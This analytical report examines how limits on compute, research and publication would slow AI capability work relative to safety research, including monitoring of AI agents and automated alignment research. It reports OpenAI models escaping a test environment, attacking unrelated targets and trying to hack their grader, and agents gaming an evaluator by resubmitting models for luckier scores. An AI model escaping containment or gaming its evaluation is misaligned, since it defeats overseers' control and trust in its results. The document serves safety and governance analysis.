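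The disagreement is also partly about how to divide credit between AI and compute. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to run the extra experiments, so it is reasonable to credit AI with their effect. But judging a restriction on compute requires estimating what would have happened without the extra compute. With a fourfold gain in productivity, Greenblatt's formula gives a fourfold speed-up if research compute keeps up and a 2.1-fold speed-up if it doesn't. That difference is a strong reason to take limits on research compute seriously, even if METR's 80 percent is correct under its own way of assigning credit.

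### What researchers have measured and what they have guessed

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A forecast like that depends on many numbers besides the two exponents, and there is almost no data for some of them.

Cunningham and colleagues set out which ones. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in chips or staff. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than one:

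(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both grow by an estimated threefold a year, so the return is one. Assuming better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable, the capability gain from better algorithms is the same 6.5 found from training runs. The condition is then met if one extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by about 15 percent.

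| Quantity | Best available figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in capability from training compute | 6.5 index points per 2.7-fold increase | Regression across many models |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.5 to 10 times a year | Indirect estimates that disagree, with little data on models since 2024 |
| Growth in laboratory staff | 2 to 3 times a year | Total headcount, not researchers |
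| Growth in experiment compute | About 3 times a year | Growth in the world's stock of AI chips |
| Share of research spending on AI labour | None | No published data |
| Substitution between labour and experiment compute | 0 to 2.6 | Whitfill and Wu's two models |
| Gain in research effort per index point | About 9 percent | Anthropic employees' own estimates |

The last row matters most and has the weakest support. Anthropic's engineers reported that the Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. That works out to 9 percent for each of the 16 index points gained since early 2025, which is below the 15 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research takes the claim to mean that AI helps as much as if employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and calls this very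 unlikely.

Even if the fourfold figure is right, it covers only the labour part of research effort. Under Greenblatt's exponents, the gain per point would be closer to 5 percent if experiment compute stayed fixed. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to rise as models improve. They published their estimate in September 2026, before METR's assessment.

Randomised trials are better evidence than surveys, and METR has now run a small one. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot measures how much a more capable model speeds up the same work, but it covered a single task with a clear score,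 so the result may not carry over to choosing what to research.

*Efficiency vs Capability*, also by Tadepalli, tries to avoid relying on surveys by splitting AI's contribution to research into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. Both matter because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks as capability improves, and the tasks that only people can do limit progress however efficient the chips become. With fixed compute, research can therefore sustain its own acceleration only if capability and efficiency each improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

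The paper estimates capability from METR's data on task length. Since 2023, the length of task that AI completes half the time has doubled every 131 days, and the distribution of task lengths implies that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold of one. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws.

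That 49 percent is not the probability that such an acceleration will happen, as the paper explains. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result. The model's main value for substitution between tasks, 0.61, comes from an earlier economic model of automation, not from data on laboratories. Most importantly for compute limits, the model includes only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out compute for training and experiments. A shortage of experiments could therefore stop an acceleration that occurs in the model.

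### What a cut in each use of compute would do

A cut in training compute has the most predictable effect. If a company trains its next model with a quarter of the planned compute and the same methods, the model should score about 9 points lower on the Epoch index. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and if efficiency also grows threefold a year, capability rises by about 17 points a year. The cut would therefore delay progress by roughly half a year. Permanently freezing training compute would set progress back further, because growth would have to come from algorithms alone, and some algorithmic improvements may need larger training runs to be effective.

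Cutting the compute used for experiments slows the discovery of better methods but doesn't affect existing models. If better algorithms account for 46 percent of capability growth and training runs keep growing, cutting experiment compute to a quarter slows overall growth by 18 percent with the baseline elasticity, and by 35 percent if labour cannot replace experiments at all. The effect builds up over time, so a short restriction on experiments would make little difference to capabilities.

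Chips that serve customers affect capability indirectly, through the revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect that even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow further growth in compute. They also note that most of the money AI companies spend comes from investors rather than customers, which probably weakens this effect in the short run.

The effect of cutting the compute used to run AI researchers depends on how much of the research those AIs can do. The next table combines the task model in *Efficiency vs Capability* with Greenblatt's formula. Where people and AI share the work, it assumes that AI supplies ten times as much labour as people before the cut. The cut reduces AI labour and experiment compute by a factor of four.

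| Share of research tasks AI can do | Research labour left after the cut | Pace of algorithmic progress after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 54% |
| Half | 69% | 44% |
| 80 percent | 35% | 30% |
| All, with no people involved | 25% | 25% |

When AI can do only half of the research tasks, the people doing the other half are the main constraint, so losing three quarters of the AI labour does limited damage. When AI can do 80 percent of the tasks, losing the chips also removes most of the research labour, so the labour that remains can't make up for the lost experiments.

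Better algorithms would restore some of the lost AI labour without new chips. At the rate of efficiency progress in Tadepalli's calibration, the same chip does about 2.5 times as much work each year as the year before, which would offset a fourfold cut in AI labour in about 18 months. The cut would also slow efficiency progress, so the recovery would probably take longer. If Whitfill and Wu's alternative model is right, better algorithms would not restore the lost experiments in the same way. They reduce the compute needed for a near-frontier experiment, but they also raise the capability of the frontier model it has to match, so the number of experiments a company can run stays the same.

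## Algorithms: progress under a compute limit, and limits on research itself

Better algorithms can make up for some missing chips, but a limit on compute may also slow the search for better algorithms. If it doesn't slow that search enough, governments could restrict the research itself. A limit on research is harder to define and check than a limit on compute, and safety researchers use many of the methods it would restrict.

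### What it takes to find a better method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The innovations come from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers published detailed accounts of the training. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, then added up the results.

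The totals count arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developing the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Barnett also recorded how fast each team's hardware could calculate, because some methods need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads a training run across many chips, took negligible FLOP to develop but used hardware nearly 600 times as fast as the Transformer's. In all, nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP.

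Barnett then checked how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps. About half would have fit under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and about half under a hardware cap of eight H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The estimates leave out the compute used for failed experiments, for the earlier research that each paper built on, and for later tests at larger scale. They also cover only published pretraining methods, so anything that OpenAI or Anthropic keeps secret is missing. But researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to save it. Under a cap they would run smaller experiments and stop the weak ones sooner, so a cap may block fewer innovations than the count implies.

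A cap set today might do more than the historical record suggests, because innovations are using more compute over time. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while computing speed per dollar improved only 1.3-fold. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow progress. But the trend doesn't prove that new ideas need more compute. Teams with more hardware used more operations, so part of the growth probably comes from researchers using whatever hardware they had.

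The bigger problem is that the survey counts every innovation equally. If the methods that remain available under a compute cap contribute little, progress could slow far more than we would expect from the count.

### Why some methods are worth more at scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that language models became roughly 20,000 times as efficient to train in about a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated which innovations produced that gain by training small models with and without each one and comparing how much compute the models needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain.

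That left most of the improvement unexplained, so they looked for scale-dependent innovations, whose benefit grows with the amount of compute, and found two. One was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. A 2020 rule, named after its lead author Kaplan, put too little into data, and a 2022 rule introduced with the Chinchilla model corrected this.

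Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply become gains that add, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total.

Much of what looks like steady invention may come from a few old ideas that help more as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each word and is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A developer who trained a larger one every year would measure no progress relative to ordinary Transformers, because the model would always be about twice as efficient. Relative to LSTMs, the same developer would measure progress of about 63 percent a year without inventing anything,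 because the advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. That measured progress would stop if training runs stopped growing.

Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The total also falls well short of the earlier estimate, and the experiments did not cover better training data.

Much of the progress in pretraining efficiency seems to come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a representative public training recipe and dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on every combination, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. With the newest data and recipes together, efficiency rose by about 57 percent a year. Because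 the compute budget was small and did not grow, this rate is a rough guide to how fast progress would continue under a very strict cap on training runs. On a log scale, it is about 40 percent of the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found while training runs were growing.

Patel and Han think work on model design mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. A developer barred from large training runs gets little from that. But Patel and Han's experiments leave out synthetic data and everything after pretraining, so real progress under a compute cap could be faster than 57 percent a year.

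### Cheap to find, valuable only at scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several methods on nanoGPT, a compact open version of GPT-2. Their models had about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the table, a gain of 2 means that a model with the method reached the same error as the baseline in half the training steps.

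| Method | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation stabilises training, and rotary embeddings encode each word's position in a text. Both methods helped the smaller and larger models. Combined with FlashAttention, which mainly reduces running time, they gave a gain of about 3.5 in the smaller model. The last two methods reduce the memory or computation a model needs to relate words to one another. They made the smaller model less efficient but did little harm to the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits may slow progress but can't prevent all of it, because some methods help at any scale.

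The experiments only partly support this. The combined gain fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, so even the methods said to work at any scale depended on scale. The scores for the last two methods in the larger model also look unreliable, because both methods ended with a lower error than the baseline and so should have scored at least 1. The evidence for large scale-dependent gains comes mainly from published results that Sanderson and colleagues collected, such as a 20- to 50-fold gain for the Transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain for mixture-of-experts models.

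Barnett and Gundlach's team seem to disagree about whether algorithmic progress needs compute because they measured different things. Barnett measured how much compute it takes to find a method, and Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the method helps at a given scale. The Transformer's development would have fit easily under Barnett's GPT-2 cap, but the Transformer is most valuable at scale. Its 352-fold gain applies to a training run with over 300 times as much compute as its inventors used in all their experiments.

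This explanation works less well for the Chinchilla rule. At the small scales Kaplan's team tested, the old and new rules give nearly the same efficiency, and they differ much only in larger training runs. Later researchers traced the original mistake partly to the small size of those experiments, so a tight cap on experiments might have kept the mistake hidden. A researcher limited to the smaller nanoGPT model would also have had good reason to give up on sparse attention.

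It is unclear how often small experiments mislead in this way. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) responds to an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson to the nanoGPT study, which Josephson co-wrote. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. If so, a cap at eight H100s would block more discoveries than Barnett's count suggests, but a cap just below the size of a frontier training run would block very few.

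A cap on training runs alone would therefore probably let researchers keep discovering better algorithms but leave much of the value of those discoveries unused. This slows capability progress while the cap holds. It also builds up an overhang, because a developer that regains access to large training runs can apply all the scale-dependent methods found in the meantime.

### Why a fixed threshold catches less over time

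Many proposals treat a training run as dangerous once it uses more than a fixed amount of compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects that weaken such a threshold. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same spending on compute buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead.

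When nobody limits training, the two effects together give some warning. Dangerous capabilities probably appear first at the few companies with the most compute, and other developers reach them later. Governments can watch those companies closely, and the companies can use the time before others catch up to build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

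A fixed compute threshold removes the leaders' advantage in scale but doesn't stop either effect. Each year, developers who stay just below the threshold can train a more capable model, and more developers can afford to do so. Eventually, developers can legally train a model that would have exceeded the threshold when the rule began. The table shows how long that takes for a model that initially needs ten times the permitted compute.

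| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the estimate comes from | Time until the model fits under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small models, pretraining only | 5.1 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 1 year |
| 16-fold | Catch-up estimate, median | 10 months |
| 60-fold | Catch-up estimate, weighted average | 7 months |

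The last two rows come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any developer has needed to reach a given benchmark score. All these figures are uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a range of 2- to 50-fold around its own guess. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that efficiency estimates often measure different things, even when their numbers match. It attributes one well-known estimate, for the cost of running models, mostly to distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

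Epoch AI cites an early case of distillation in which the smaller model kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. But distillation requires a stronger model to learn from. If a threshold stopped frontier training worldwide, other developers would eventually run out of better models to copy, so the fastest rates in the table probably wouldn't last. If the threshold applied in only one country, they could keep learning from models trained elsewhere.

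Regulators can lower the threshold as methods improve, but then they have to find and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the smallest group they need to monitor shrinks by a factor of nine in two years. If this continued long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous.

### Legal bans on AI research

To avoid that outcome, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning some of the research. Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors, including Barnett, belong to MIRI's technical governance team. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence until it is safe, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for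 this doesn't exist yet.

The treaty starts with limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold.

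Researchers could still develop many new ideas under these limits. The experiments behind the Transformer used about 250 times less compute than the level at which monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps with little warning as well as steady yearly gains. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone was worth nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. An entirely different approach to AI might also need far less compute than current methods.

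The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training with scattered chips outside monitored facilities, on more efficient AI chips, and on better ways to make them. An international body would classify restricted research as controlled, which could continue under supervision, or prohibited. Countries would have to stop anyone from doing prohibited research, and they could not support it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain free.

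A ban limited to new algorithms would miss a lot of progress. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a recent DeepSeek model, says the developers used standard methods for training after pretraining. It attributes essentially all the gains from that stage to better data and practice environments. The draft treaty addresses this by including data selection and data generation in its definition of AI methods.

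Enforcement would rely heavily on watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and offers of asylum. Inspectors would also check the code of every monitored training run, because an unfamiliar method would be a sign of secret research. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers working on a different approach with ordinary hardware could be hard to detect.

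AI agents have since made this harder. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to help create superintelligence just by running, so monitoring could focus on training. OpenAI's agents now put in more workdays than its human researchers. Interviews and employment records reveal little about agents' research, so inspectors would also need to know what the agents were working on. According to the proposal, controls on running models would be more invasive and might not be reliable.

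Most safety research would probably remain legal. Testing a model or studying its internal workings doesn't normally make training more efficient, and developers could keep running the models they already had. The international body could also exempt safety evaluations from the limits on training.

The research ban has no general exemption for alignment research, and some of that research produces new training methods. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and Barnett lists it among the sources of algorithmic progress after pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues describe constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, as a method that enables capabilities. An improved version of either method could make models both safer and more capable, and regulators could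 restrict it because of the capability gain. The 10^23 limit on further training would also hinder anyone trying to retrain a large existing model to behave more safely, unless the international body granted an exemption.

### Secrecy about methods

Secrecy rules let research continue but forbid sharing the results. AI companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons, and governments can require secrecy by law. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private researcher, produced it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies forbid inventors to disclose or even use their own inventions.

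A company can enforce secrecy by limiting which employees see its code and results, and a government can check publications and patent applications. Neither can stop employees who move to a rival from remembering what they learned, or competitors from training on the output of a public model.

The company that holds a secret can still use it, so secrecy may not slow the most advanced developer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the efficiency gains that all companies share from those specific to one company. Among top-scoring models, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, far more than either kind of efficiency gain contributed. Both kinds mattered much more for the smallest models that reach a given score. This suggests that secrecy would delay small models that match existing capabilities more than it would slow the frontier. Secrecy would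 therefore weaken the access effect, and a fixed compute threshold would stay useful for longer.

Secrecy hinders safety research. Outside researchers can't study or reproduce training methods they don't know about, so they may spend their time on outdated designs. They also can't fully check what companies claim. For example, Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on research acceleration. Safety methods protect people only if the developers of dangerous models use them, so keeping the methods secret defeats much of their purpose.

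One compromise is to publish safety methods and keep capability methods secret. This works for a test of whether a model deceives its users. It is harder for a new alignment method, since other developers may need to know how the model was trained before they can apply the method. US rules on cryptography show the risk of restricting a technology that also protects people. Until 1996, the US government treated encryption as a weapon to limit its spread, although encryption also protects ordinary users.

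### Norms against publishing

Researchers can also agree not to do or publish certain work. The best-known precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists adopted voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. AI researchers could likewise agree to withhold methods that make training much cheaper.

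Conferences, funders and employers can respond when a researcher breaks such a norm by publishing, but outsiders can't see whether researchers are sharing a method privately or using it inside a company. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

Barnett's survey suggests that a norm limiting publication could slow some capability research considerably. Every innovation it lists came from a public paper, and only 5 of the 17 listed for DeepSeek-V3 were DeepSeek's own. Without the papers behind the other 12, the company would have had to find those methods itself or do without them. Companies with large secret research programmes depend less on public papers, so the norm would slow them less.

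The norm would also restrict the people who take the dangers of AI most seriously, many of whom work on safety. If they stopped publishing results that might help capability research, other safety researchers could not check or build on those results, while capability researchers who don't share the concern would carry on. Some proposals rely on openness instead, for instance by having developers publish how much compute they use for safety to deter capability work.

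### Which research would lose more

Of these limits, a legal ban on better training methods is the most likely to slow capability research more than safety research. It targets the methods that make models more powerful, while a lot of safety research studies existing models. Regulators could protect new alignment methods by classifying work on them as controlled rather than prohibited. The draft treaty forbids teaching and publishing only for prohibited research, so safety researchers could still share controlled work.

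In practice, even a well-designed ban might hurt safety more than capability progress. Researchers who publish openly are easy to supervise, while a government or company determined to build more capable AI can hide a small project. Regulators may also reject doubtful safety proposals, because people would blame them for approving a dangerous method but might never notice the loss of a useful one. If training runs can still grow, capability developers can make progress by scaling them up, but safety researchers may have no substitute for an alignment method they aren't allowed to develop.

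A fairly small slowdown in safety research could cancel the benefit of a ban. In the earlier illustration, dangerous capability was three years away and adequate safety five. *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates that better algorithms supply 46 percent of capability growth. If a ban halves that contribution while training runs keep growing, dangerous capability arrives after 3.9 years. The unprotected period then shrinks from 2 years to 1.1 if safety research is unaffected, but exceeds 2 years if the ban slows safety research by more than about 15 percent. Even if a ban stopped all algorithmic progress, adequate safety would arrive before dangerous capability only if the ban slowed safety research by less than about 10 percent.

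A ban combined with a cap on training runs, as in the draft treaty, can work despite much more harm to safety research. If methods don't improve and training runs don't grow, dangerous capability gets no closer, and safety research can catch up even at a reduced pace. At half its normal pace, it would need ten years to catch up instead of five. The treaty would have to hold for all ten years, despite covert projects and countries that never joined.

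## What safety research uses: compute, capable models and ideas

The compute exponent of 0.2 for safety research in the earlier illustration was only an assumption, but some safety researchers now publish what their projects cost, and Anthropic has reported how much of its research compute goes to safety. The projects with published costs needed very few chips for their experiments. A compute limit could still slow safety research, because AI agents now do some of the work and they also run on chips.

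### What each kind of work consumes

Theory uses the least compute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) analyses how automated safety research could go wrong. It had four authors at the UK's AI Security Institute and relies on argument rather than on training models. Gan's mathematical model of how a laboratory should divide its compute had a single author and runs in a web browser. Theorists can do without capable models as subjects, but they have started to rely on them as assistants. Gan, for example, used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code.

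Interpretability researchers need a model's weights because they study the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The compute they need depends on how much of the model they try to understand. One method in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a small classifier called a probe to search each layer of a four-billion-parameter model for a signal that separates true statements from false ones. No training run on that model took more than two hours. Mapping much of what happens inside a frontier model takes far more compute, and outsiders can't do it unless the developer shares the weights.

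Research on alignment training methods can also take little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) looked for ways to train ten faults out of small open models, including deception, power seeking and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one H200, a chip about as fast as the H100, so the 1,601 recorded attempts used roughly 800 chip-hours. Even at the chip's top speed, that is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would start monitoring a single training run.

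The same project allows a rough estimate of the compute exponent. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, for up to eight hours each, to propose their own methods. Testing one of these ideas took three half-hour training runs, so an idea could cost $1,200 in researchers' time and a few dollars in computing time. If an input's exponent equals its share of spending, as it should for someone minimising costs, the compute exponent of this work is close to zero when people do it and close to one when agents do it, because nearly all the spending is then on compute. The assumed 0.2 lies between the two, and the right figure for a laboratory probably depends mostly on how much of the work it has handed to agents.

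Research on supervising strong models with weaker ones needs two models that differ in ability, but both can be small. Wen and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Their agents cost $18,000 to run, or about $22 per agent-hour, including the chips for the experiments.

Dangerous-capability testing takes little training compute because testers run a finished model, but they need access to the new model, since testing last year's system doesn't reveal what the new one can do. Testing may also require access to people and records, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did. Anthropic tracks how far Claude can take over AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and had Claude investigate and grade how much of the work AI did.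 Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

Monitoring differs from most safety research because the compute it needs grows with the use of AI. Anthropic checks its agents' actions before they take effect, and an analysis of more than a billion agent decisions in August found that the system had blocked about 0.002 percent, or some 20,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read the 50 or so with the highest priority. Nearly all of this monitoring is inference. If a compute limit halved the number of agents at work, it would also roughly halve the monitoring they need, so a general cut should harm monitoring less than most research.

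Safety researchers also need other people's ideas. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a survey of published methods before each run, and the agents relied on it heavily. Of the methods the agents proposed against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98 percent built on one known approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey, the best method closed 21 percent of the gap to perfect performance instead of 29 percent. Stopping the agents from reading one another's results reduced the share closed by about six percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier argument that secrecy about methods would slow safety research.

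### Capable models as an input

Small models are enough for only some of this work. Anthropic has long held that effective safety research needs close contact with frontier systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses a similar point to explain why a slowdown is worthwhile now but was not in 2023, when the idea of a pause first attracted wide attention.

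Amodei doubts that researchers could have made good use of extra time from a slowdown in 2023, because the models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, manipulation or hacking. Amodei compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Amodei believes a slowdown that gained even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment.

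OpenAI's unreleased models escaped a test environment in July 2026, which supports what Amodei says about current models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. Researchers could not have observed anything like this in 2023.

But the claim about 2023 seems too strong. Wen and colleagues took their research problem, and the baseline their agents had to beat, from a paper published that year. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers, also dates from 2023. Researchers would have used extra time then to start research programmes rather than to learn from rich examples, and those programmes might now be further along. Amodei was also running a frontier laboratory in 2023, and the argument supports his decision to continue.

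Amodei compared the models of 2023 to bacteria next to today's, but today's may be just as primitive next to models that could escape human control. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely put a dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. So researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments on weaker and safer models, and judge how well it applies to the model they care about. That judgement gets harder as models improve, because stronger models have more ways to misbehave. A sufficiently advanced model might, for example, try to influence its own training.

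The evidence on whether results carry over to larger models is mixed. Chen and colleagues applied their best methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw the right signal out of the larger model, and that the idea may be sound. They could only find out whether it carried over by testing it on the larger model.

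Some critics want more effort to go into work that doesn't depend on any particular model. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* urges the company to give more weight to conceptual research, relative to its usual approach of testing supervision methods on each new generation of models. A proof remains valid when a stronger model appears, but it applies to real AI systems only if its assumptions describe them accurately, and researchers need real systems to check that.

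In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that good engineering practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. If Mowshowitz is right, developers could learn a lot about those practices from today's models without learning how to control superintelligence.

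How long researchers have with each model also matters. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, safety researchers would have the most informative models for only a few weeks before competition forced the company to resume racing.

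Amodei's argument is in tension with the earlier model, in which a general compute limit favours safety most while people still do most of the research. Models advanced enough for researchers to learn a lot about alignment from them can also do a lot of research. So extra time becomes more valuable at about the point when a general compute limit stops being a good way to get it. This is a reason to prefer restrictions that exempt safety work.

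### AI agents as safety researchers

Chen and colleagues' project is one of the most detailed tests so far of whether agents can do alignment research. For each of the ten faults, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper, trained the target model and submitted the result to a separate evaluator. It could see the other agents' scores and code. The rules barred it from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the target model's general abilities.

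The agents made progress on all ten faults, and in every case the best method also helped on a test the agents had never seen. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, so a full 48-hour run with five agents cost under $1,000, not counting the chips used for training.

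Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison wasn't fair. The people had one attempt each and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, and when scores are noisy, the best of many will look better than it is. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of cases, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

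They also tested something closer to what laboratories would need in practice, using an existing model to align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to design training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on only about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the audit covered only the ten faults Sonnet 5 had been working on. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were also just two points apart on the Epoch index, which is about six weeks of progress at the rate estimated earlier. An agent that can align a model six weeks ahead of it may not be able to align one a year ahead.

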